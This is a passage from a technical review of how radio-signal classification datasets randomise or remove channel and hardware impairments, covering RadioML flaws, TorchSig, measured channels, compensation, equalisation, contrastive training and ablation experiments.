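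This brings the families' distributions closer together but does not make them identical. After the random resampling, the other single-carrier schemes have between 1.5 and 3 samples per symbol, so a value outside that range still indicates plain FSK or MSK. This probably does little harm, because FSK is easy to distinguish from the other families anyway and the value does not identify the exact scheme.

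OFDM needs a different solution because its 12 classes differ only in the number of subcarriers, from 64 to 2,048. If subcarrier spacing were constant, signals in the largest class would be 32 times as wide as those in the smallest, and a network could identify the class by measuring bandwidth. TorchSig makes every OFDM signal fill half the sampled band, so the more subcarriers a signal has, the closer together they are.

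This also makes the OFDM task harder. With $N$ subcarriers in half the band, the spacing is $f_s/2N$ and each symbol lasts $2N$ samples, not counting its cyclic prefix (a copy of the symbol's end, placed before it). A symbol lasts 128 samples with 64 subcarriers, but with 2,048 it lasts 4,096, which is the length of the whole example.

TorchSig randomises the other properties of OFDM signals independently of one another:

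- Half the examples use one modulation scheme on all the subcarriers, and the other half choose a scheme for each subcarrier separately.
- The prefix is either an eighth or a quarter of the symbol's length.
- Half the signals have a subcarrier at the centre frequency.
- Half pass through a low-pass filter, while the others have smoothed symbol boundaries.

Bandwidth can also be part of what a classifier is meant to recognise. The synthetic dataset in *Transfer Learning for RF Domain Adaptation* has separate classes for FSK with a carrier spacing of 5k and FSK with a spacing of 75k. Giving both the same bandwidth would remove the difference between them. A designer therefore has to define the classes before deciding which properties to randomise.

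### RML22 and the faults in RadioML 2016

Sathyanarayanan, Gerstoft and El Gamal introduced the RML22 dataset in a 2023 paper, which Sathyanarayanan's dissertation reprints. They examined the code behind RadioML 2016 and also concluded that its repeated seed produces an almost static channel. RML22 changes the seed for each stream and raises the maximum Doppler frequency from 1 to 70 Hz, so the fading varies much more.

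They corrected several other faults:

- **Noise.** A mistake in the formula doubled every SNR in decibels. An example with the label −10 dB really has an SNR of −20 dB, and the intended range of −20 to 20 dB became −40 to 40 dB.
- **Frequency offset.** RadioML's offset hardly drifts from zero, so RML22 begins each example at a random offset of up to 500 Hz.
- **Phase.** RML22 adds a random rotation, which RadioML lacks.
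- **Analogue signals.** RadioML repeatedly uses the first 10,000 samples of a podcast, which come before the speech begins and contain little but noise. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues recommend choosing random parts of the recording instead.
- **Gaussian FSK.** RadioML sets the modulation index, which controls how far the frequency moves, to about 0.03. RML22 uses 0.5, the value in Bluetooth.

The last two faults are in how the signals for particular classes are generated, so randomising the channel would not correct them. Such faults can severely reduce accuracy. At SNRs above −5 dB, a network trained on RadioML 2016 recognised none of RML22's Gaussian FSK signals, while one trained on RML22 recognised all of them.

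Sathyanarayanan and colleagues took many of RML22's settings from existing standards and equipment. The symbol length comes from the LTE mobile standard, the clock rate from a commercial software radio, and the echoes from a standard channel profile for cities. This makes each setting easier to justify, but it does not guarantee that the settings together produce varied data.

The city profile has delays of up to 5 microseconds. RML22 has only 30,000 samples per second, so its samples are 33 microseconds apart. If the generator follows the profile, all the echoes arrive within a small fraction of one sample interval. They make the signal fade and rotate but hardly blur one symbol into the next. Training on RML22 would therefore do little to prepare a network for the longer echoes in Sig53.

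The frequency offset is also modest. RML22 assumes a 1 GHz carrier, so 500 Hz is only 0.5 parts per million, while PySDR gives 25 parts per million as the tolerance of an inexpensive radio. RML22's largest offset is 1.7% of the sampling rate, compared with 16% in Sig53.

RML22 leaves out IQ imbalance, amplifier distortion and leakage from the receiver's oscillator. It also includes only single-carrier signals sent from one transmitting antenna to one receiving antenna.

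Sathyanarayanan and colleagues found another shortcut in the message itself. They made one version of the data from random bits and others from the plain text of Shakespeare and Sherlock Holmes:

| Training text | Tested on random bits | Tested on Shakespeare | Tested on Sherlock Holmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random bits | 61% | 58% | 58% |
| Shakespeare | 58% | 73% | 73% |
| Sherlock Holmes | 56% | 71% | 73% |

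Networks trained on English did better on English, even when it came from a different author, but lost the advantage on random bits. They had apparently learned patterns in how the text becomes symbols. The text made the task easier, though it was not a confound because all the digital schemes carried the same kind. Real radios usually scramble or encrypt their data, which removes these patterns, so random bits are the safer choice.

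### Wideband captures and hardware effects in TorchSig

Sig53 has one signal in each example. Its successor, WBSig53, simulates a receiver that picks up a wide band containing several signals at once. *Large Scale Radio Frequency Wideband Signal Detection & Recognition* (Boegner, Vanhoy and colleagues, 2022) describes 550,000 captures of 262,144 samples each, with about two million signals in total from the same 53 schemes.

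For the impaired version, TorchSig adds noise to every capture. It reverses the spectrum of half of them, and has a 25% chance each of shifting the time, shifting the frequency and changing the sampling rate. It also applies two impairments from a list of seven that includes Rayleigh fading, IQ imbalance and missing samples.

All the signals in a capture share these impairments. The channel is still independent of the modulation scheme, but sharing it is unrealistic because signals from different transmitters normally reach a receiver by different paths. A network could learn to use the distortion of one signal to correct another, which would not work if their channels differed. Boegner, Vanhoy and colleagues acknowledge the simplification but expect the data to be challenging enough to be a useful starting point.

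*TorchSig 2.0* (Oh, Mullins and colleagues, 2025) separates the transmitter's effects from the receiver's. It applies up to 12 transmitter impairments to each signal individually, then adds the signals and noise together and applies up to 13 receiver impairments to the total. Both lists include phase noise, clock errors, amplifier distortion and quantisation (the rounding when a converter represents a signal with a limited number of bits).

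Most of these impairments have a 75% chance of being applied, and a few have a 25% or 50% chance. Only the random phase offset always applies. If the draws are independent, about one signal in 200,000 receives every impairment on both lists, compared with about one in eight for Sig53's six impairments. Oh and colleagues justify leaving some out by noting that not every receiver has a noticeable IQ imbalance, for example, so a network should learn to recognise signals with and without it.

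The default ranges represent radio hardware of low, medium and high quality, and users can change them. Users can also set one bandwidth range for a whole dataset, which helps prevent bandwidth from depending on the scheme. Two datasets from the same software may therefore have very different distributions, so the exact settings matter when researchers compare results.

The two lists cover only hardware effects, so users have to add multipath fading separately. The hardware models are also simplified. In a real receiver, raising the gain can strengthen the signal while leaving most of the noise unchanged, but TorchSig 2.0 changes both equally. Oh et al. state that they imitate hardware effects without simulating the circuits that cause them.

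### Channels calculated from maps

Another option is to simulate places and let their layout determine the channel. *CSRD2025* (Chang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) does this for about 10% of its 10 million simulated scenes. The maps come from OpenStreetMap, a public mapping project. They cover 25 types of place, including dense city centres, suburbs, farmland and deserts, with ten areas of two kilometres by two kilometres for each type.

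A ray-tracing program calculates how radio waves bounce off and bend around the buildings between a transmitter and a receiver, so the delays and strengths of the echoes follow from the geometry of the scene. Sig53 instead draws them at random, without reference to any particular place.

The other 90% of scenes use conventional Rayleigh and Rician fading, mainly because ray tracing takes more computation. For these scenes, the designers still have to choose the ranges, which are one to three additional paths, speeds of 1.5 to 28 metres per second, and IQ imbalance of up to 5 dB and 5 degrees. Both kinds of scene also include varied amplifiers and phase noise.

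The SNR also results from the simulation and depends on the transmitter's power, the distance and the noise from the receiver's electronics. Most signals have an SNR between 0 and 50 dB, with the largest group between 35 and 40 dB. This distribution may be realistic for the simulated distances, but it gives a network fewer weak signals to train on than a uniform distribution would.

Chang and colleagues also let bandwidth depend on the modulation scheme, symbol rate and pulse shape. This may reflect how real systems work, but it allows a network to use bandwidth as a clue to the class, a shortcut that Sig53 is designed to limit.

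The classes are also uneven. The dataset has 100 modulation types. The most common ones, such as on-off keying, have more than 4.5 million training signals each, while many of the densest QAM schemes have only 200,000 to 500,000. A network that learns these proportions will tend to choose a common scheme when the signal is unclear, and will do worse if the proportions change.

The maps consist mainly of buildings, so smaller objects that reflect radio waves are largely missing. Chang and colleagues split the data into training, validation and test sets by frame number, and do not mention holding out any areas for testing. A model could therefore score well on the ray-traced test signals partly because it was trained on signals from the same 250 areas.

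The full dataset has more than 25 million recordings and takes up about 200 terabytes, which Chang and colleagues consider too expensive to host. Instead, they provide the software, settings and random seeds so others can reproduce the data.

### Channels measured on site

Trudeau, Chun and colleagues, in *Measure Once, Train Often*, avoid guessing the ranges by measuring channels in the place where the classifier will work. They call the method channel-measurement augmented training (CMAT). A transmitter sends a known OFDM signal, and the receiver compares what arrives with what the transmitter sent. If $X[k]$ is the known signal on subcarrier $k$ and $Y[k]$ is the received one, the estimated channel is

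$$\hat{H}[k] = \frac{Y[k]\,X^*[k]}{|X[k]|^2}$$

where $X^*$ is the complex conjugate of $X$. Repeating this produces a collection of measured channels. To make a training example, the software generates a clean signal, picks a channel at random from the collection and multiplies the signal's spectrum by $\hat{H}[k]$. Every class uses the same collection, as with matched draws.

The test signal has to cover a wider band than any signal in the dataset. Trudeau and colleagues used 1,201 subcarriers across about 18 MHz. Once they have the measurements, they can add a new modulation scheme without returning to the site, because they only need to generate clean signals for it.

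A transformer network was trained with different numbers of measured channels from an indoor laboratory to test how many measurements the method needs. With purely synthetic training data, its accuracy on real signals from the laboratory was about 40%. One to five measured channels raised accuracy to between 60% and 70%, and 100 to 250 raised it to about 80%.

The first few channels help so much because the measurements are similar to one another. In the laboratory, three underlying patterns accounted for 90% of the variation between channels. Trudeau and colleagues suggest collecting at least five measurements per pattern, or 15 in this case. More appear worthwhile given their accuracy results, and they recommend about 2,000 as a cautious choice for most places.

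They also compared measured channels with simulated fading. The simulated channels did much worse with the simulation software's default settings. Adjusting the settings to roughly match the laboratory closed much of the gap, although CMAT still did better at high SNR. This suggests that much of the benefit came from using suitable ranges, so a researcher who tests random fading only at its default settings may underestimate it.

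CMAT leaves out some distortions that other generators include. Trudeau and colleagues correct the frequency offset before estimating each channel, so the measurements do not provide realistic offsets for training. The measured channels also include the response of the radios used to measure them, which may differ from that of the radios used when the classifier is deployed.

More fundamentally, CMAT and Sig53 have different aims. In Sig53, Boegner and colleagues vary the channel widely so that a network cannot depend on a shared one. With CMAT, Trudeau and colleagues want the network to learn the characteristics of a particular site, which is reasonable if the network will stay there. Where the channel hardly changes, this comes close to training on a shared fixed channel, and the network may need new measurements and retraining if someone moves the receiver or rearranges the room.

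## What randomising costs, and removing the channel instead

Random distortions stop a classifier from depending on one channel, but they can also hide evidence that it needs. If $R$ is the original signal, $Y$ its label and $g$ a distortion drawn without regard to the label, then

$$I(Y;\, g\circ R)\;\le\; I(Y;\,R)$$

A distorted signal never carries more information about the label than the original, but it sometimes carries just as much. For example, the phase of a new signal is unpredictable, so random phase rotations remove nothing that a modulation classifier could have relied on. Other distortions hide useful evidence, but engineers can sometimes avoid this loss by estimating the distortion and undoing it.

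### Distortions that damage the label

In transmitter identification, part of the carrier frequency offset comes from the device and can help identify it. Training with random offsets discourages a network from using that information. Cekic and colleagues accept this loss because oscillators drift with temperature and age, and a capable attacker can imitate another device's offset in software. They add that a system that often receives signals from a device could track the slow drift and treat a sudden jump as suspicious. Randomising the offset therefore makes more sense for a fingerprint that has to last for months than for one that the system updates every few minutes.

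Resampling causes a similar loss when classes differ in symbol rate. Suppose two classes use the same modulation scheme, one with two samples per symbol and the other with three. Sig53's random resampling, which multiplies the sampling rate by 0.75 to 1.5, would spread the first class over 1.5 to 3 samples per symbol and the second over 2.25 to 4.5. Because these ranges overlap, even a perfect measurement of the symbol rate would give only 83% accuracy.

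Some resampled signals from the first class would be identical to unaltered signals from the second but keep their old label. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses such edits, which change the content that the label describes. In a simulation with a linear classifier and noiseless data, one such edit among 1,000 examples reduced accuracy to zero on signals whose shortcuts pointed to the wrong class. The correct rule no longer fitted every training example, while a shortcut that the edits had left in place still did. Regularisation, which penalises large weights, made the classifier more tolerant of these errors.

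Random distortions can also make an example impossible to learn from. If a simulator applies flat Rayleigh fading and then adds noise at a constant level, about 9.5% of examples lose at least 10 dB of SNR because their received power drops below a tenth of the average. A dense constellation may then be unrecognisable, but training still penalises the network for a wrong answer, so the network can only guess the label or memorise the example.

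### Augmentations that need each other

Perenda, Bovet and colleagues (2024), in *Channel and Hardware Impairment Data Augmentation for Robust Modulation Classification*, measured how augmentations affect one another. They started with 100 simulated signals for each modulation scheme, all at 18 dB and with no impairment except noise. They then made altered copies in four ways:

- adding more noise;
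- rotating the constellation by one angle;
- stretching it along the I or Q axis, to imitate unequal gain in the two circuit branches;
- rotating each sample further than the one before, to imitate a frequency offset.

Rotation and stretching each helped with one kind of impairment and hurt with another. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for a deep convolutional network on 11 schemes when they applied one operation to the noisy copies:

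| Operation | Rayleigh fading | Rician fading | IQ imbalance at 18 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | +13.5 | +15.8 | −20 |
| Stretching | −7 | −2.4 | +6.3 |

Geometry may explain why rotation did so much harm. Stretching QPSK along the I axis leaves one point in each quadrant, so a network trained on a single orientation can still recognise it. A network trained on every orientation must rely more on the distances and angles between points, and stretching changes both. Perenda and colleagues conclude that training data should include rotation and stretching together. The best balance was half as many stretched copies as rotated ones, because more stretching lowered accuracy under fading.

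The stretching may have been largely unnecessary, because a network trained without it on plentiful undistorted signals already tolerated a gain error of 5 dB. The same network lost 61 percentage points at 18 dB when the sampling clock was off by 2 parts per million, and about as much with a frequency offset of 2 kHz. A clock error that small shifts the timing by less than a thousandth of a sample over 128 samples, so the simulated clock error presumably changed the carrier frequency too.

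Perenda and colleagues compared the full combination with training on undistorted signals that covered every noise level:

| Test signals | Change with 11 schemes | Change with 20 schemes |
|---|---|---|
| Noise only | −6.7 | −7.9 |
| Rayleigh fading | +13.5 | +16.8 |
| Rician fading | +17.2 | +12.0 |
| Frequency offset, 18 dB | +44.6 | +33.8 |
| IQ imbalance, 18 dB | −5.6 | +3.4 |

The distortions themselves probably account for only part of the drop of about seven points in the first row, which covers signals that have only noise. The comparison network also had 140 times as many original signals as the augmented one, with 1,000 for each scheme at each of 14 noise levels. Most of the new errors confused one QAM scheme with another, and Perenda and colleagues attribute these to having too few original signals to show all the transitions between symbols.

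Stretching causes a more direct problem in the set of 20 schemes, which includes amplitude and phase-shift keying (APSK), whose points lie on concentric rings. Under IQ imbalance, the network confused APSK with QAM because stretching makes the two look more alike.

When the test signals combined fading with hardware impairments, the network trained on undistorted signals was about 20% accurate. At high SNR, augmentation raised accuracy to 65% for 11 schemes and 55% for 20, while training on the same mixture of impairments as in the test raised it to 80% and 70%. Perenda and colleagues attribute the 15-point gap between the two methods to augmentation's poor imitation of fading. None of their four augmentation operations adds a delayed copy of the signal, so none can reproduce echoes that blur one symbol into the next. Errors remained even with matching training data, probably because some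 signals were too distorted to classify, although a better network might have recognised more of them.

Starting with cleaner signals also helped, as augmentation can add noise but not remove it.

### Datasets randomised only in part

If a designer randomises the channel in some examples but lets it depend on class in others, the channel is an imperfect confound. Xu, Zeng and Paisley (2026) studied this case in *Intervention, Not Shared Latents*, using a toy model of a system that predicts sound from video. Each input combines one of eight events, which determines the sound, with one of eight appearances, which does not. The appearance matches the event in a share $\rho$ of the training examples and is random in the rest. Appearance is the clearer signal, so it offers an easy shortcut.

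The table gives the mean squared error on test examples with random appearances. Because of noise in the data, the error cannot be much below 0.001.

| Training steps | $\rho=0.80$ | $\rho=0.90$ | $\rho=0.95$ | $\rho=0.99$ | $\rho=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.0033 | 0.0049 | 0.0099 | 0.0519 | 0.1046 |
| 1,500 | 0.0018 | 0.0021 | 0.0028 | 0.0216 | 0.1131 |
| 6,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0011 | 0.0012 | 0.0015 | 0.1320 |

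Longer training weakened the shortcut at every correlation up to 0.95 and at 0.99. At exactly 1, longer training strengthened it because no training example contradicted the shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* reports the same order of learning on coloured handwritten digits, where the network learned the colour quickly and the digit became dominant only later.

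These results suggest that a small share of randomised examples can be enough, but the toy model makes the task easier than real data would. Each step uses 256 examples, so 6,000 steps at a correlation of 0.99 include about 13,000 examples that contradict the shortcut. A real dataset may contain only a few such examples, which the network could memorise.

Partial confounding did more lasting damage in an experiment with photographs. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) added a shortcut to CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Accuracy on clean images was 78.2% at a correlation of 0.5, 74.8% at 0.8, 58.5% at 0.95 and 10.2%, or chance level, at 1. At 0.95 the network had learned a good deal about the objects, but its accuracy was still about 20 points lower than at 0.5.

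The damage also depends on how hard the real task is. As Xu and colleagues made the event easier to recognise under perfect confounding, the shortcut's effect shrank from a 263-fold increase in error to a 2.7-fold one. By this reasoning, a leftover link between channel and class is more dangerous when identifying radios by barely detectable flaws than when classifying modulation schemes with obviously different constellations. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) shows mathematically that a shortcut can be correlated with the label in training without dominating the network's decisions, and that a network that does adopt the shortcut will not necessarily fail every test.

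The choice of examples to randomise matters as much as their number. When Xu and colleagues confounded only half of the events, the error on those events was about 40 times as high as on the others. Randomising the channel for only some radios or modulation schemes would therefore probably not protect the rest.

In another version of the toy model, each of three nuisance factors determined the event perfectly. Randomising one or two of them did not help, and the error rose slightly, from 0.160 to 0.201. Randomising all three reduced it to 0.0001. When each factor matched the event only 80% of the time, randomising just one cut the error from 0.0040 to 0.0005.

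Alavi explains how removing one shortcut can make some predictions worse. In his linear model, the classifier multiplies the odds from each piece of evidence. Suppose that in training, the hardware flaws favour the right one of two radios by 4 to 1, the frequency offset by 9 to 1 and the channel by 3 to 1. On a new day, the offset points to the wrong radio while the channel happens to point to the right one. The classifier still picks the right radio, by $4\times3=12$ to 9. If the designer had randomised only the channel, it would pick the wrong one by 9 to 4.

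In the worst case, both shortcuts point to the wrong radio. The classifier then favours the wrong radio by 27 to 4 without randomising and by 9 to 4 with random channels. If the offset were randomised instead, it would favour the right one by 4 to 3, so it would be correct in every case. Alavi proves that accuracy in the worst case never falls as designers cover more shortcuts, though accuracy in particular cases can. His calculation assumes that every training example receives the random distortion. When he edited only half of them, the classifier kept using the shortcuts that the edits were supposed to remove.

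Later training can also bring a shortcut back. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) found that networks relied less on a visual cue if it predicted the label poorly early in training, but fine-tuning on data with a strong shortcut quickly undid the benefit. A network trained first on random simulated channels and then on one day of recordings would face the same risk unless the random channels continued during fine-tuning. The study also found that blurring or otherwise degrading a cue often did not help if the cue still predicted the label.

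All of these experiments concern confounds. None tested a fixed channel shared by every example, which has no correlation with the label to weaken. Adding a few examples with other channels should still help, because training on them would penalise a rule that works under only one channel, but how many a network needs is unknown.

### Estimating and removing a frequency offset

Compensation means estimating an impairment and undoing it before classification. It works best when the receiver knows part of the signal in advance. WiFi packets, for example, begin with a short sequence that repeats every 16 samples, followed by one that repeats every 64.

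Without an offset, samples one repetition apart would be equal. A frequency offset turns the later one by an extra angle. If the offset is $\nu$ turns per sample and the sequence repeats every $L$ samples, then, ignoring noise,

$$r[n+L] = r[n]\,e^{j2\pi\nu L}$$

The receiver can therefore estimate the offset from the average angle between the pairs:

$$\hat\nu=\frac{1}{2\pi L}\,\angle\sum_n r^*[n]\,r[n+L]$$

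where $\angle$ is the angle of a complex number and $r^*$ is the complex conjugate of $r$. Multiplying sample $n$ by $e^{-j2\pi\hat\nu n}$ then removes the rotation.

Cekic and colleagues make a coarse estimate with $L=16$ and refine it with $L=64$. The longer gap is more precise because the same offset produces four times the rotation, so noise matters less. But rotations that differ by a whole turn give the same angle, so at WiFi's usual 20 million samples per second, the longer gap can measure offsets only up to about 156 kHz, while the shorter gap can measure up to 625 kHz. Some of their recordings were at 5.8 GHz, where 40 parts per million is 232 kHz, so they needed the coarse estimate first.

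On a new simulated day, compensation gave 96.4% accuracy, within about 3 points of the result on the original clean recordings. The paper gives two conflicting figures for random offsets, 91.5% and 87.1%, so compensation was better by about 5 or 9 points, depending on which is right.

The method works so well because the receiver estimates a single number, the offset, from hundreds of samples. Echoes barely interfere because a channel that stays constant during the preamble distorts every repetition in the same way. The angle between repetitions therefore still depends only on the offset, except in the first few samples.

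Compensation removes the transmitter's share of the offset along with the receiver's, so it removes the same clue that randomising does. It also needs a known protocol. A modulation classifier usually has to work before anyone knows the scheme or where the preamble is, so it has to use less reliable "blind" estimates.

### Why equalising a channel is harder

Equalising means undoing the echoes. The receiver estimates the channel $\hat H[k]$ from a known sequence $X[k]$ and its received version $Y[k]$, much as Trudeau and colleagues did on site, and then divides the received data by that estimate:

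$$\hat X_{\text{data}}[k]=\frac{Y_{\text{data}}[k]}{\hat H[k]}$$

Cekic and colleagues found that equalising for multipath was 26.5 percentage points less accurate than augmentation, even with 20 simulated days of training data. When the frequency offset also varied, equalising gave only about 10% accuracy, whether they combined it with random offsets or with offset compensation. They conclude that the distortion left after equalising was large enough to mask the hardware flaws.

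Removing the channel requires estimating a separate complex number for every frequency, each from far fewer samples than are available for estimating a single offset. Errors are larger where the channel is weak. If echoes reduce the signal at some frequency to a tenth of its amplitude, dividing by the channel restores the signal but also makes the noise there 20 dB stronger. Ordinary receivers can tolerate such errors because they only need to decide which symbol each sample is nearest to, but a fingerprinting network has to detect deviations much smaller than the distance between symbols.

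Equalising may also have removed some of the flaws directly. The channel estimate includes every difference between $Y[k]$ and $X[k]$, including any that the transmitter caused. Cekic and colleagues' network received only the preamble, which contains the sequence used for the estimate. Dividing that sequence by the estimate made from it returns something close to the ideal sequence, whichever radio sent it. Cekic and colleagues do not discuss this possibility. A test on the rest of the packet would show how much it matters.

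The result does not rule out equalising in general. In Al-Shawabka and colleagues' study, equalising raised accuracy on another day for the DARPA devices, whose hardware differed more and whose flaws were presumably harder to obscure.

The best results with both factors came from removing the frequency offset and randomising the channel. With ten days of training data, this gave 89.0% accuracy, compared with 77.8% for randomising both. With 20 days the advantage shrank to about one point, but in the fully simulated data it was still more than five points.

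Cekic and colleagues also tried subtracting a reconstruction of the ideal signal, including its estimated channel and offset, and training on the remainder. When only the offset varied, this method combined with augmentation reached 93.2% accuracy, between the results for augmentation alone and compensation. When the channel varied too, it did worse than augmentation alone because errors in the channel estimate stayed in the remainder.

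### Cancelling the channel by division

In *Towards Scalable and Channel-Robust Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification for LoRa*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) cancel the channel without estimating it. LoRa is a long-range radio system for small, cheap devices, and each packet starts with several identical frequency sweeps.

They first cut the opening into short overlapping segments and compute the spectrum of each, which gives a spectrogram, a grid with time along one axis and frequency along the other. Column $m$ is approximately

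$$S_m[k]=H_m[k]\,F_m[k]$$

where $H_m$ is the channel and $F_m$ is the spectrum of what the transmitter sent, with its flaws. Dividing each column by its neighbour gives

$$\frac{S_{m+1}[k]}{S_m[k]}=\frac{H_{m+1}[k]}{H_m[k]}\cdot\frac{F_{m+1}[k]}{F_m[k]}\approx\frac{F_{m+1}[k]}{F_m[k]}$$

The result is the channel-independent spectrogram. It relies on the channel staying nearly constant between columns, which are 128 microseconds apart. This assumption is safe at walking speed. Even at a Doppler frequency of 10 Hz, the highest that Shen and colleagues simulate, the channel stays roughly constant for about 42 milliseconds.

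The division has a drawback, because it cancels anything else that multiplies neighbouring columns equally. If a transmitter's filter always weakens one edge of the band, for instance, the division removes that flaw along with the channel. Flaws that depend on the signal itself, such as amplifier distortion, can remain. Dividing by a very small value also amplifies noise.

*Towards Channel-Robust and Receiver-Independent Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* compared this representation with ordinary spectrograms and raw IQ samples. The training data came from ten LoRa devices half a metre from the receiver, with random simulated channels added. The test data came from six other locations, from two with a person walking around, and from two in which the person carried the device.

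Ordinary spectrograms with contrastive training did best in all ten tests. They reached 91.2% accuracy in the hardest test, where a person carried the device out of sight of the receiver. Channel-independent spectrograms did worse, even with the same contrastive training. The researchers suspect that the division used to remove the channel also removed useful hardware features.

The mathematics supports that explanation. On a logarithmic scale, the channel is simply added to the transmitter's spectrum:

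$$\log|S_m[k]|=\log|H_m[k]|+\log|F_m[k]|$$

Dividing neighbouring columns is the same as subtracting their logarithms. A network that receives the ordinary spectrogram can learn to do this subtraction wherever it helps, but one that receives only the differences cannot recover what the subtraction removed. Doing the subtraction in advance might still be better with little training data or no realistic channel simulator, but the study did not test this.

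### Training on pairs of distorted copies

Ordinary augmentation asks the network to give every distorted copy the correct label. Contrastive training also compares the copies with one another. The training program passes a signal through two random channels, and the network turns each copy into a list of numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$. A common loss is

$$\ell=-\log\frac{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(z_1,z_2)/\tau}}{\sum_{k\ne1}e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(z_1,z_k)/\tau}}$$

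where $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, and the sum covers all the other copies in the batch. The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar copies. The loss is low when the two copies have similar features and the other signals have different ones.

This version needs no labels, so researchers can use it to pretrain on old recordings of other devices before training on their own. In the same LoRa study, this pretraining raised accuracy from 25.9% to 77.2% in one test with 20 labelled packets per device. With 200 packets per device, the benefit almost disappeared.

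Both copies in an unlabelled pair come from one recording, so they share its original channel and receiver, and the loss rewards the network for recognising those too. The loss also pushes apart different packets from the same device. With 42 devices in the pretraining data and 32 signals in each batch, most batches would have contained such packets. The study's second stage addresses both problems by pairing packets that two different receivers recorded from the same device, and by also training the network on the labels.

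For modulation classification, Perenda, Rajendran and colleagues, in *Contrastive learning with self-reconstruction for channel-resilient modulation classification*, used labels to choose the pairs, so that signals with the same scheme counted as similar. They combined three losses: the contrastive loss, the usual classification loss, and a loss for reconstructing the original signal from its distorted copy. Average accuracy on 11 schemes was:

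| Training loss | Noise only | Rayleigh fading | Rician fading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 80.95% | 68.93% | 59.71% |
| Contrastive | 55.95% | 52.01% | 45.84% |
| All three | 81.65% | 68.76% | 61.06% |

All three rows use augmented data. With 1,000 labelled signals per scheme, adding the contrastive and reconstruction losses changed accuracy by less than 1.5 points, so most of the robustness came from the distorted copies. The contrastive loss did poorly on its own, partly because the researchers froze the features before training a classifier on them.

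The extra losses appeared more useful when labels were scarce. With two labelled signals for each scheme and noise level, the combined method was 70.5% accurate on signals with noise only, compared with 49.5% for the better of two ordinary networks trained on augmented data. The networks also differed in design, which may explain some of the gap.

In a toy model that isolates the effect more cleanly, Xu and colleagues added a penalty whenever the prediction changed with the appearance, and compared this with training on relabelled copies. The two methods were equally accurate when every example had a label. When only 2% of examples had labels, the penalty gave about two thirds as much error as the copies, since it could also use the unlabelled examples. Applying the penalty to the network's internal features gave about 12 times as much error as applying it to the predictions. This is a reason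 to combine contrastive training, which acts on features, with a loss on the final answer.

### Matching the treatment to the nuisance factor

Compensation suits a distortion that a receiver can describe with very few numbers and measure precisely. Randomising suits one that is easy to simulate but hard to measure, provided that the simulation leaves the label intact. The best treatment can therefore differ between the two radio tasks:

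| Nuisance factor | Modulation classification | Transmitter identification |
|---|---|---|
| Phase | Rotate at random over the full circle | The same |
| Received power | Scale every signal to the same power | The same |
| Frequency offset | Randomise, as the preamble is usually unknown | Estimate and remove, unless the system can track its drift |
| Echoes | Randomise | Randomise, starting from clean recordings or several days |
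| IQ imbalance | Randomise moderately, together with rotation | Keep the transmitter's share, which helps identify it |
| Sampling rate | Randomise, unless symbol rate defines the classes | Use the protocol's known rate |
| Message content | Use random bits | Keep only the part that every device sends identically |

In the last row, removal is simple and complete. Shen and colleagues discard everything after the opening of each packet, because a network could otherwise identify the device by its address instead of its flaws. They also scale each signal by its average power, so that the network cannot use the distance to the receiver. Scaling does not equalise the SNR, so random noise is still needed.

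Contrastive training is worth adding to these treatments when labels are scarce. None of them deals with a change that nobody has identified, such as the altered state that AlHazbi and colleagues suspected after a restart. A designer cannot simulate or estimate an effect without a model of it, but recordings made across many restarts, temperatures and places can include it.

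## Tests that change the training data

An ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one part of a system to measure how much it matters. To ablate training data, researchers change one property of the data and keep the network, the training procedure and the test set the same. If two training sets differ only in their channels, a consistent difference in accuracy must come from the channels.

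The comparison needs several networks per training set, because training starts from random weights and results vary from run to run. It also needs a suitable test set. Researchers who train on simulated signals often test on signals from the same simulator, so they learn little about how the network would perform on real signals.

### Eleven training sets for shortwave signals

*RF Signal Classification with Synthetic Training Data and its Real-World Performance* (Scholl, 2022) met both requirements. The task was to recognise 20 types of shortwave signal, including Morse code, radio fax, AM broadcasts, voice and many digital text modes. Scholl simulated eleven training sets of 120,000 signals each, trained the same nine-layer convolutional network five times on each set, and averaged the five accuracies.

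The test set contained about 135,000 pieces of real signals, recorded off the air with an online receiver at the University of Twente. They came from different frequencies, seasons and times of day, and mostly from different transmitters, so recognising one station or one day's channel would not have helped. They all came through the same receiver, so the results may not carry over to other receivers.

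Each of the first eight training sets kept the impairments of the one before and added or widened one. The last three each added a different fading model to the eighth:

| Training set | What changed | Effect on accuracy with real signals |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | No impairments | Starting point, above 40% |
| Frequency offset | Up to 250 Hz either way | Large improvement |
| Phase offset | Random rotation | Very little |
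| Sample-rate offset | 0, 0.5% or 1% either way | Slightly better at high SNR, slightly worse at low SNR |
| Noise, high SNR | 5 to 25 dB | Better, even below 5 dB |
| Noise, full range | −15 to 25 dB | Better below 5 dB and slightly better above it |
| Impulsive noise | Bursts like those from lightning, in some examples | Slightly better at high SNR, slightly worse at low SNR |
| Receiver filter | Random width | Large improvement at low SNR |
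| CCIR 520 fading | 7 channel types, echoes up to 2 ms late | Clear improvement |
| ITU 1487 fading | 10 channel types, echoes up to 7 ms late | About the same as CCIR 520 |
| Extended fading | 15 channel types, including extreme ones | About the same as CCIR 520 |

Guessing would score 5%, so even the clean signals were useful for training. The best training sets contained no real signals and gave an accuracy of 95% at high SNR.

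The receiver filter is an example of a hidden constant. The earlier noisy sets had noise spread evenly over the whole recorded band, but in the real recordings a filter had already removed most of the noise outside the signal's band. The even noise was much like a shared fixed channel, present in every training example but missing from the test signals. Accuracy at low SNR rose once Scholl varied the filter's width.

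All three fading models use two paths whose strength and phase vary randomly, but with widely different settings. The choice between them may have mattered little because shortwave signals send symbols slowly. The fastest digital type in the set sends 125 symbols per second, so each symbol lasts 8 ms, longer than the largest delay in any of the models. Higher symbol rates would make the delays more important.

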